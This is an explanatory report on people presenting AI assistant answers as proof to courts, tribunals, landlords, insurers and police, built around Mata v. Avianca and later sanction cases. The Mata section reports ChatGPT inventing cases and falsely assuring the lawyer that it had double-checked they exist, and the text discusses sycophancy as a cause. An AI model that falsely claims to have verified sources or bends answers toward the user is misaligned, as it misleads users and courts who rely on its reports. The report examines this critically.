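# AI assistant answers used as proof in disputes with courts, police, landlords and insurers

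## What does it mean to use a chatbot's answer as proof?

An AI assistant is a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, that answers questions and drafts text. People in disputes have begun to give what these assistants write to judges, police officers, landlords and insurers' claims handlers. These outside readers see only what the user passes on from the conversation. Some users only want help with the wording, while others offer the text as proof, expecting the outside reader to accept a claim about the law or the facts because an assistant produced it.

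The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. An experienced lawyer used the chatbot, and the unusually full court file includes his prompts, the replies and his sworn testimony.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York in August 2019. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late, because the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights, allows two years to sue. Mata needed to show that something had paused the two-year limit. One possibility was Avianca's bankruptcy, which began in May 2020 and put most lawsuits against the company on hold under US law.

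Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work for Mata, had practised for about thirty years, always in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT because he thought it was a "super search engine", Weiser and Schweber reported in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (2023). The judge, P. Kevin Castel, found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue" that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. The reply described the treaty and the bankruptcy rule in general terms and said the answer depended on the law of the country where the suit was pending, but still concluded that the time limit had been paused. It cited no cases. ChatGPT then made up cases when Schwartz asked for them with prompts such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases".

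The brief was filed on 1 March 2023. Schwartz could not appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read the brief for style but had not read any of the cases it cited. The main case was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew anything. Castel also searched for the cases without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

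Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for most of those copies. *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, published by The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints his sworn declaration. In it, he said that two of the nine came from his research service, ChatGPT supplied partial versions of six, and he could not find the other one. LoDuca filed the copies on 25 April. The programmer Simon Willison went through the court file a month later and noted in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023) that five of the attachments were scans of screenshots, with an arrow button from the ChatGPT page still visible on them.

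The invented opinions look right at a glance, but reading them exposes errors. *Varghese* begins as a claim over a man's death and then, without explanation, becomes a different man's complaint about losing his seat on an overbooked flight. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as precedent. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party to a case there since the court's electronic filing system began in 2010.

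On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. At some point Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that, "upon double-checking", the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. It also replied that the other cases were real. In his *Affidavit* (2023) of late May, Schwartz swore that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content" and attached undated screenshots, which suggested that he had received this assurance before filing. In his June declaration he said he had asked only after the 4 May order, when the fake opinions were already before the court and he already suspected the answer. Castel counted the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

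On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The court dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late. Castel wrote that there was nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers for failing to check the cases and, more than that, for standing by them for weeks after both their opponent and the court had questioned them. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had owned up in March or April.

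### How a model comes to write such things

Invented cases of this kind are called fabricated citations. They are a form of hallucination, which is false content that a language model, the system inside an assistant, produces as if it were fact. Understanding why this happens requires a rough idea of how the model produces text.

The model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the conversation so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model until it predicts a vast body of existing writing well, then train it further to reply as a helpful assistant would.

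That loop does not include looking up a case. A legal citation has a rigid form (two names, a volume, a page, a court, a year), and a model trained on many citations can fill it in plausibly whether or not the decision exists. The volume and page that ChatGPT gave for *Varghese* belong to *J.D. v. Azar*, a real ruling by another court. Models have improved greatly since 2023 but still sometimes invent citations, partly because of what developers reward in training and testing.

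The model continues a text that includes the user's own words, so a user who asks for one side of a dispute tends to get only that side. The software also usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. When Willison asked ChatGPT to summarize *Varghese* in May 2023, it sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes apologized that it could find no information about the case. Many assistants can now search the web and give the model real documents before it replies. This helps, but the model still generates the wording in the same way.

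Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, and training on users' approval encourages it. *Mata* is probably not a very good example, although it looks like one. Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue a position and find support for it, so its answers were one-sided at least partly because he had asked for that. He also later said that he expected a no when he asked whether *Varghese* was real. Willison guesses that ChatGPT reproduced a pattern in written text, where people who answer the question "are you sure?" mostly claim to have checked.

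The fine was a sanction, a court's penalty for misconduct in a case, which can range from a warning to the loss of the case. Castel imposed it under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who files a paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule applies equally to lawyers and to people who represent themselves, known in the United States as "pro se" litigants. Eight days before the *Mata* penalty, a court in Maine dismissed a pro se litigant's complaint for citing two fabricated cases and ordered the litigant to pay legal fees and costs, according to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. Pro se litigants now account for most of the more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work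 Against Real Court Records* (2026), which takes the figure from the same database.

### Four uses of an assistant's output

Schwartz used ChatGPT's text for several purposes, each with a different problem. This report separates four uses. The categories are its own and have no legal standing.

1. Authority: the user offers the output to show what the law says, for instance that a ruling exists and settles the point.
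2. Finding: the user offers the assistant's conclusion about the facts, or about a document, as if an independent examiner had reached it.
3. Draft: the assistant supplies the wording, and a person adopts it as their own letter, complaint or statement.
4. Record: the user offers the chat to show what the user and the assistant wrote in it.

The brief of 1 March used ChatGPT's output as legal authority. Once a citation is on the page, it hardly matters that an assistant produced it, because anyone with a legal database can check whether the Eleventh Circuit decided *Varghese*. That makes fabricated citations comparatively easy to catch. Real cases that do not support the point they are cited for take more work to catch, and Castel found those in the brief too.

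A finding is harder to test. ChatGPT's statement that *Varghese* existed was a finding about a document, presented as the result of a check it had no means of making. The court could test that finding by asking the Eleventh Circuit's clerk. But if a tenant sends a landlord an assistant's opinion that the damp in a photograph comes from a leaking pipe, the landlord has no register to consult. The opinion is only as reliable as the photograph, the tenant's description and the model's ability to judge the cause of damp.

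The worth of a draft depends on the person who adopts it. A tenant can reasonably ask a chatbot for a firm letter, read it, agree with it and sign it. Adoption was the problem in *R v Gibson*, an English criminal case from September 2026. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how a police officer uploaded a victim's interview to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", meaning the statement that tells the court how the crime has affected the victim. The officer quoted the sentencing guideline and said the aim was "to achieve the highest sentence". The text drew on the interview, but the officer had used Copilot to choose words for their effect, and the court was to take them as the victim's. The judges left the 44-month sentence unchanged. They also ruled out the method for every kind of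 witness statement that police might draw up, according to the summary of the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026).

When Schwartz attached his screenshots in May, he was using the chat as a record to show that ChatGPT had misled him. A chat can be good evidence of that even if every sentence in it is false, but it needs to be complete, unaltered and dated. The screenshots had no date, which is how Schwartz came to give two accounts of them. The longer chat log he attached in June was more useful to the court because Castel could quote the prompts from it.

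The same answer can be put to different uses at different times. Schwartz received ChatGPT's reply about *Varghese* as a finding and later filed it as a record. He had made a more damaging shift earlier, when he asked ChatGPT to argue, which is a request for a draft of one side's case, and then treated the result as research into what the law was.

### What the outside reader does not see

The prompt is usually the first thing missing when a chatbot's answer is used as proof. Judge Castel had the brief on 1 March but did not get the prompts until 6 June, after two orders to explain. In *Gibson* the prompt mattered more than anything in the statement itself, because nobody could tell from a moving account of a crime that a police officer had asked the chatbot for something "tear-jerking".

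Someone who sees only the assistant's answer can't tell what the user left out of the prompt. In the prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz asks for support and never asks whether courts had ruled the other way. According to Inner City Press's live notes of the hearing (2023), Castel asked him whether he had asked ChatGPT what the law was or only for a case on his side. Users can also leave out facts. If a policyholder describes a burst pipe but doesn't mention that a plumber had warned about it months before, the assistant may give a sound answer based on that description, and the claims handler who reads it won't learn about the warning. Judges expect a lawyer's brief to be partisan and discount it accordingly, but an assistant's text often has the even tone of a reference work, and a reader who doesn't know how it was produced may not think to discount it.

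People who use a chatbot's answer as proof also tend to leave out its caveats. ChatGPT's first reply to Schwartz contained a hedge about differences between countries. The hedge was poor, since the Convention aims at a uniform time limit, but it gave him a reason to look further. Every page of the site also carried a footer warning that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The brief included neither the hedge nor the warning. LoDuca did give the court a partial caveat with the supposed opinions in April, swearing that they might be incomplete because they were only what an unnamed "online database" made available.

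Even a warning printed on the text may not be enough. Castel appended *Varghese* to his order with a watermark forbidding anyone to cite it as legal authority. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text anyway and linked the citations in it. Within a few days they had replaced the text with an image.

Finally, a chatbot's answer comes with no witness to question. At a hearing that lasted nearly two hours, Castel could put Schwartz under oath and ask how he knew what he claimed to know. Asking an assistant the same question only generates more text. Even the text of *Varghese* was not fixed. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, if Avianca's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the opinion, they would have read a different version from the one Schwartz had. An assistant with a search tool may truthfully report that it has checked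 a source, which the ChatGPT of early 2023 could not do, but a reader who sees only the pasted sentence cannot tell whether the assistant checked anything.

The user knows what they typed and what they left out but may have no idea where the answer came from. Schwartz testified that when he read Avianca's objections, he thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere."

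## How have courts responded to invented legal citations?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting cases like *Mata* in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. By 23 November 2026, his public database held 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. But Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

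Charlotin includes a court or tribunal decision in the database if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though he makes exceptions, which he calls judgment calls. Many entries record a warning rather than a penalty, and the court did not always know where the false material came from. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

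The count is a minimum, because a false citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, the court writes about it, the decision becomes public and Charlotin finds it. If a judge can't find a cited case and simply ignores it, the false citation isn't counted. Coverage also depends on how open a country's courts are, which is partly why 1,492 of the 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026 were American. Nobody knows how many filings people now write with AI, so the total can't be turned into an error rate.

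For *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Zheng (2026) searched public decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 and found 111 in which the court flagged non-existent cases. There were 7 such decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Zheng counted at least 211 non-existent cases in total, a minimum because in 54 of the decisions the court mentioned false cases without identifying them. Zheng, a former litigator, now builds a citation checker, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the decisions he counted are public.

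### Who files them

Self-represented litigants outnumber lawyers in each of these collections. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's October count (59%) and 87 of Zheng's 111 decisions (78%). For the United Kingdom, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64 of 100 entries under self-represented litigants and 18 under lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warns that his figures don't show which group makes more errors. Nearly half of his entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer.

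The lawyers in the American cases mostly work alone or in small firms. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms involved in 114 cases from Charlotin's database, all decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Half of the 129 firms were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The false material came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases and from the defence in 35. A tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

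Pfefferkorn does not compare the 90% with the share of all American lawyers who work in such firms. She says these firms dominate the profession, so some of that figure reflects where lawyers work in general. Her explanation is still plausible: these lawyers have heavy caseloads and little support, and many can't afford the main legal databases. Her sample also includes two firms with more than a thousand lawyers.

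### The duty to check

American federal courts could already punish the use of invented citations under Rule 11. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla quotes a federal appeals court's 2024 statement that lawyers must, at a minimum, "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they cite, so a database search showing that a case exists is not enough.

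English lawyers have a similar professional duty. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court said that lawyers who research with AI must check what they find against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments or a reputable legal publisher, before using it. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they answer for the work of a trainee. The court added that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure their colleagues comply.

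Some courts have since required parties to certify their citations or disclose their use of AI. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's rules so that anyone filing a document must verify that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. Ontario requires parties to certify that every case in their written argument is authentic, and Canada's Federal Court requires them to disclose the use of generative AI. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a circuit-wide certification rule but declined to adopt one, according to Vaquill.

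Zheng doubts that disclosure or certification rules will do much. A judge learns from a disclosure that someone used AI, but not whether the cases are real, and a self-represented litigant who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases will sign a certificate in good faith. That seems right for people unaware of the problem, but a certificate might still help if the form explained it and where to look up a case for free.

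Some judges have gone further and demanded copies of the sources. In January 2026 a federal court in Montana ordered a self-represented litigant to file a hard copy of every authority he cited, which requires him to find each one. This doesn't always work, because Judge Castel also ordered copies in *Mata* and received opinions that ChatGPT had written.

### Three lawyers and their clients

Frederick Ayinde sued the London Borough of Haringey because it would not house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, wrote that the Housing Act 1996 required the council to house him during the review. Under the Act, a council "may" do this but does not have to. She cited five nonexistent cases in support. The reference number she gave for one of them, *El Gendi*, belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates.

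The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the five cases. The law centre acting for Ayinde asked Forey for copies several times and got none. Forey drafted a reply, which the law centre sent to the council on 5 March. In it she called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and suggested that the council look for supporting authorities itself. In April a judge ordered Forey and the law centre, a charity with little public funding, to pay the council £2,000 each, and required a referral to their regulators. The judge could not tell whether Forey had used AI. She denied it, but the evening before the next hearing she filed a statement saying she might have relied on AI summaries in her search results without realizing what they were.

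In June the High Court used the case to set out what it could do to a lawyer who files false authorities. Its options range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. If the deception was deliberate, it can refer the lawyer to the police, and the maximum sentence is life. The judges wrote that criticism alone would rarely be enough. They nonetheless decided against contempt proceedings for Forey and for the solicitor in a second case they heard with hers, as the New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports. Haringey had by then housed Ayinde, so the false cases did not make him lose his claim.

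The client in *Flycatcher*, Affable Avenue, fared worse. It was one of many companies that a toy business was suing over trademarks and allegedly stolen goods. In June 2025 its lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief citing more than a dozen non-existent cases. The lawyer for another defendant, who had good reason to want the brief to succeed, emailed him a list of the errors and gave him a day to tell the court. Feldman asked that lawyer to check his corrected draft, then falsely claimed that he had already told the court.

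Failla ordered him to explain himself. In his answer, he invoked the scribes of ancient Assyria and argued that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata*, supporting this with a quotation that does not appear in the *Mata* ruling. In August he submitted another brief with another non-existent case, although he had correctly cited the real one earlier in the same lawsuit. When Failla asked him at a hearing how a quarter of his cases came to be hallucinations, he corrected her, saying it was 14 out of 60.

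Before ending a case as a punishment, judges in Failla's court generally weigh bad faith, harm to the other side, whether there is a pattern, whether and when the lawyer corrected the error, and whether it is likely to happen again. In February 2026 Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. She also told the plaintiffs to apply for legal fees from Feldman, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. Affable's remaining remedy is presumably to sue its lawyer for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes. The default judgment is easier to justify as a response to three bad filings than as a fair result for Affable, since the misconduct Failla describes is Feldman's.

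In the New Mexico case, Stephen Aarons represented Oscar Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children, in his appeal. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other material, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses ChatGPT had invented, including statements about what the gunman was wearing. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him for discipline, according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

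Aarons used ChatGPT's output as a finding about a document, and the only way to check it was to read the trial record. The justices said he had shown a lack of remorse and of concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake. A public defender took over the appeal that month. The error could have damaged his client's only route out of a life sentence, and the fine was the same as in *Mata*.

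### Self-represented litigants

Ralph Massetti sued an investment firm in Florida and cited authorities that the court could not locate. The firm asked for sanctions, but in January 2026 the court recommended denying them because Massetti had no lawyer, had tried to correct the citations and had voluntarily dropped the case. The same month, in *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeals court found that nearly all the case law in one woman's supplemental brief appeared to be fictitious. It still decided her appeal on the merits and cautioned her about AI tools.

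This leniency is common. Of the 30 decisions about self-represented litigants that Charlotin had logged in early 2026 for the period from 14 to 26 January, 21 ended with a warning or no recorded penalty, as did 7 of the 17 decisions about lawyers. The sample is small, and the lack of a recorded penalty may only mean that the court had not finished with the matter.

Courts sometimes punish people without lawyers. In the same two weeks, a court in California fined one person $500 and a court in Texas recommended dismissing another's case for good. Those who escape a penalty still lose any argument that relied on the false case. In *Lepp v. Mallett*, a plaintiff in Michigan gave the court a "Legal Analysis Report" produced with ChatGPT-4o. The judge refused to consider it because it contained false citations and misstated the law, and denied her motion.

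### When the court relies on an invented case

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge issued an order refusing to reopen the divorce without noticing that two of the cases it relied on do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as lawyers for the winning side often do in American trial courts. The wife pointed out the false cases on appeal, and in 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

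Judges and their staff have also introduced false material. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders in 2025 and later told the US Senate that someone in their chambers had used an AI tool in drafting them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) notes that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had publicly criticized both rulings. Charlotin's entry for a January 2026 decision of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, in India, lists a judge as the AI user and counts four fabricated cases.

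These errors matter more than errors in a brief because a court's order has legal force and other lawyers may cite it. The legal publishers Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning at the top of any decision that discusses suspected hallucinations, and they aim to leave the false citations unlinked. By 5 June 2026, Lexis had labelled 889 decisions this way and Westlaw 797, according to UNC Law Library. Both had occasionally linked a false case to a real one that shared its citation. These measures seem to be working so far, since only one other court has cited *Varghese*, the main invented case in *Mata*, and it did so while disciplining a lawyer. But the publishers can label only what someone has recognized as false, and the order in *Shahid* would have carried no warning if the wife had not appealed.

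### Have the penalties deterred anyone?

Penalties have grown. A New York judge wrote in April 2025 that sanctions tended to fall between $1,500 and $5,000. By the end of the year, an Illinois court had ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500. The largest sums cover the hours opponents spent trying to find false cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon lawsuit, fines and fees came to about $110,000, and the court permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. A federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising before it for three months, according to the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

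In Vaquill's count, the median payment was $3,000 where a court ordered one, and only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Those odds might not deter lawyers much, especially since they leave out everyone who was never caught.

For two years the number of cases rose along with the penalties. American entries involving lawyers went from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, then reached 361 by mid-October 2026. These totals alone don't show whether penalties deter people, because greater use of AI could explain the rise even if penalties deterred many.

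Repeat offenders are stronger evidence that penalties often fail to deter. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case in her sample, including one whom courts caught four times within 30 days. An Alabama lawyer whom the state's Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026 had promised to stop and then cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Feldman carried on after direct warnings from a judge.

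Publicity has not reached everyone either. In the autumn of 2026, more than a year after *Ayinde*, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the English High Court. The Guardian traced the error to an AI answer in an internet search. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account, in which two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". If she did not recognize the search result as AI output, checking the case would have helped her much more than knowing about the penalties.

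The best evidence on the other side is that Charlotin's totals fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November and would end at around 200 at that pace. Penalties may have contributed, but Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools.

Slow reporting may also explain some of the fall. The database held 712 cases at the end of December 2025, but judging by the quarterly figures, about 940 of its current entries date from before 2026. Charlotin must have added more than 200 of those late, and he will probably add to the recent quarters too. He also told Bloomberg Government that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much". Because the count depends on one person, any trend in it calls for some caution.

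The mistakes may also be changing. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. These are harder to catch, so a fall in recorded cases could partly mean that courts are missing more. But better models probably do invent fewer cases outright, and slow reporting probably doesn't explain all of the drop from 462 to 376 in two quarters.

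Courts give lawyers an incentive to admit to invented citations. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark in June 2026, when it suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Prompt admissions would save opponents and judges much work, though the false citation would already have been filed.

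Self-represented litigants are the hardest group to deter. They have no licence to lose and no professional training where someone might warn them, and many will bring only one case. Pfefferkorn proposes measures for lawyers, including compulsory courses on AI research tools, but she acknowledges that no number of courses or ethics opinions will reach the people who file most of the false citations.

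## What has happened with landlords, insurers and police?

Disputes over homes often go to a tribunal, which is like a court but has simpler procedures so that people can manage without a lawyer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal can decide a case from written submissions alone and accept evidence that a court would refuse. People can therefore easily submit a chatbot's answer, and much of the checking is left to the tribunal.

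### Landlords, tenants and owners

In *Geismayr v. The Owners, Strata Plan KAS 1970*, tribunal member Mennie (2025) ruled on a dispute over a loft in a flat near a ski resort. A previous owner had built the loft without getting a permit or asking the strata corporation, the body through which the owners of the building's 103 units run it. Robert and Michelle Geismayr bought the flat in October 2020, after reading minutes showing that the corporation had refused to approve the loft. They sealed the loft off from guests, rented the flat out for three ski seasons and applied for approval again. In 2023 the corporation refused and told them to remove the loft.

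The Geismayrs argued that this was unfair and listed ten decisions in which, they said, courts had ruled that a strata corporation could not make an owner undo alterations. They gave names and years but no citations, and listed their source as a "Conversation with Copilot". Nine of the cases do not exist. The tenth name matches three real decisions from 2013, none about unauthorized alterations. Mennie found real rulings that owners who alter a flat without permission cannot reasonably expect approval afterwards, and he dismissed the claim.

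The Geismayrs were more open than Schwartz was in *Mata*, since their list showed where it came from. But Mennie still had to establish that the cases were missing. The couple would probably have lost without Copilot too, because they bought the flat knowing about the refusal. A correct answer from Copilot might have persuaded them not to bring the claim. Neither side asked for expenses, so the corporation, represented by a member of its own council, was not compensated for its time.

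The Civil Resolution Tribunal warns on its advice page *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?* that its rules forbid fake cases and legislation. A party who submits them may have to pay the other side's legal expenses and compensate it for its time.

In New Zealand, landlords' agents complain more about the length of tenants' claims than about invented cases. Just before Christmas 2025, a tenant claimed NZ$40,000 from Property Brokers, which managed her rural home, saying the pH of the water made it dangerous to drink. She also complained of a retaliatory notice, disturbance and a dryer that took four weeks to repair. According to the firm's own account, *Putting the AI in Complaints* (2026), her file ran to 215 pages, including a 101-page breakdown of the sum she wanted. The firm called expert witnesses, and the Tenancy Tribunal held two hearings. On 2 April 2026, the adjudicator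 awarded her NZ$80 for the dryer.

The firm inferred from the claim's style that AI had produced it. David Faulkner, who runs the firm's property management, says in Edmunds's *AI generating 'exorbitant' claims for tenants* that two or three more claims for similar sums then arrived in the same format. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but people also wrote long, hopeless claims before chatbots existed. The $80 award is good evidence that the claim was weak, but it doesn't indicate who wrote it.

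Other property managers have the same impression. The real-estate company Bayleys surveyed 57 of its residential property managers in March 2026 for *AI enters the rental conversation* (2026). Forty-seven per cent said they frequently noticed tenants using AI, and another 39% said they noticed it occasionally. Sixty-one per cent thought AI made routine problems more likely to become disputes, while 4% thought it made them less likely. Half said AI made tenants "harder to deal with", but all of the respondents work for landlords, and a tenant who knows the law better may also be harder to deal with.

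The Tenancy Tribunal has less at stake, and its view is more mixed. According to The Lawyer Mag's *Influx of AI-generated submissions drives rollout of new use guidance*, a spokesperson said that apparent AI material had sometimes made claims much longer and more complex, but in other cases was "concise and relevant" and helped the tribunal understand the issues. Most of the nearly 30,000 applications in the previous year had no obvious AI component, so the tribunal could not determine the overall effect.

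In 2026 the Tenancy Tribunal issued guidance on AI, which the Ministry of Justice lists among its practice directions. The guidance covers AI's benefits and risks, and careless users may face extra costs or have their claims struck out, according to interest.co.nz's *Tenancy Tribunal warns applicants they face extra costs, strike-outs*. Faulkner welcomed the guidance but said the law already allowed the tribunal to award costs against people who bring frivolous claims.

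Landlords complain mainly about delays. One property manager told OneRoof that a simple application over unpaid rent now took two months to reach a hearing, up from three or four weeks. AI may have contributed, but landlords file most applications, and Property Brokers estimates that about 70% of all applications involve rent arrears. The firm suggests handling undisputed arrears claims without in-person hearings, which would save time whether or not tenants used chatbots.

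Sarina Gibbon, who runs a tenancy advisory business, thinks AI misuse often hurts tenants most. They tend to know less tenancy law than landlords, so they are less able to spot a false answer. She has seen applicants arrive expecting a huge payout and leave badly disappointed. At the hearing, an adjudicator may also question tenants about arguments they did not write and cannot explain. Gibbon still welcomes AI if it lets more people with real grievances apply, though she told the NZ Herald that she had very rarely seen it improve an application.

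### When the landlord files the false case

Landlords and property owners rely on chatbots too. Nearly Legal's *AI issues in the First Tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) and Upper Tribunal* (2026), by the housing solicitor Giles Peaker, collects five English cases from July to November 2025. In four of them, the false or misleading material came from the landlord or building owner. Three of those four involved one company, Assethold, so they are better evidence about Assethold than about landlords in general.

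Two of the Assethold cases concerned insurance. English law lets people who own flats on long leases take over the management of their building through a right-to-manage company. Assethold, as freeholder, argued that it could still insure such buildings and recover the cost. It relied on *Qdime*, a real ruling about a different kind of management company. In *Victoria Place Flats*, the judge asked Copilot the question to see where the argument might have come from, and concluded that Assethold's representative had used AI without checking its output. The representative had qualified as a solicitor but was not acting as one, and the judge reported the concerns to a senior tribunal judge.

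In *133 Blackstock Road*, Assethold again cited *Qdime*, along with a Supreme Court decision that did not support its point. It also gave a citation that matched no case. The judge ordered Assethold to explain that citation in a signed witness statement and to produce a copy of an authority for its main argument. Assethold did neither. The tribunal barred it from defending the claim and decided that the leaseholders' company did not have to pay the insurance costs.

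In *Holloway v Beckles*, the one leaseholder case in the collection, the leaseholders had no lawyer and cited three non-existent cases while defending a claim that they had broken their lease. The tribunal accepted that they had not meant to mislead it, but ordered them to pay the extra costs that the fake cases had caused. It also treated their carelessness as a reason to doubt their evidence, which is a serious risk for anyone whose case depends on their own account. A month earlier, Assethold had filed an appeal with ten false or irrelevant citations, including one to a ruling about parole hearings. It lost the appeal, but Peaker found no sign of any further penalty. He thinks the tribunal was quickly becoming more severe, which may partly explain the difference.

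The fifth case depended on whether a microwave in a hotel room counted as cooking facilities. A director of the hotel company quoted paragraph 18 of an earlier decision, which appeared to settle the point in his favour. The decision was real, but the quoted words appeared nowhere in it. He eventually accepted that the misleading passage came from AI.

The Scottish landlord Your Home Partners applied to a sheriff court, a local civil court, for £5,000 in unpaid rent from two former tenants. The sheriff, who is the judge, had the clerk explain that such claims belonged in a tribunal even after the tenancy had ended. The landlord relied on a chatbot to dispute this, and replied with two tribunal decisions and extracts from court rules and an Act of Parliament. According to Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff rejects AI-derived submissions in rent arrears claim by party litigant*, the rules and the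 Act do not exist, and at least one of the decisions was real but irrelevant. The sheriff found "a degree of recklessness" but decided against holding the landlord in contempt of court, because it had acted in good faith and had in effect withdrawn the references before the hearing. He dismissed the claim because his court had no power to hear it.

### Refused insurance claims

A policyholder whose insurer has refused a claim can give an assistant the refusal letter and the policy, then ask it to explain the decision and draft an appeal. This can be sensible because policies are long, and a person who is ill or has a flooded kitchen may struggle to work out which clause matters.

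A good appeal letter responds to the insurer's stated reason for its decision. It identifies the claim and the decision, quotes the policy term the insurer relied on, and explains why the facts satisfy that term or fall outside an exclusion. It includes proof of those facts and asks for a specific result before the deadline. If an insurer says a pipe leaked gradually and the policy covers only sudden damage, the plumber's report helps more than legal argument. If a health insurer says a treatment was not medically necessary, the most useful document is usually a letter from the treating doctor that addresses the insurer's criteria. An AI assistant can help the policyholder identify a missing document but cannot provide it.

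Karen Stevens, New Zealand's Insurance and Financial Services Ombudsman, handles complaints that people could not settle with their insurer. She told Edmunds that assistants can oversimplify policy wording, miss key exclusions and rely on foreign information that does not apply in New Zealand. Her office has also seen AI cite invented past cases as examples. An insurer wrote its own policy and will quickly spot a missed exclusion, so the policyholder is the person most likely to be misled.

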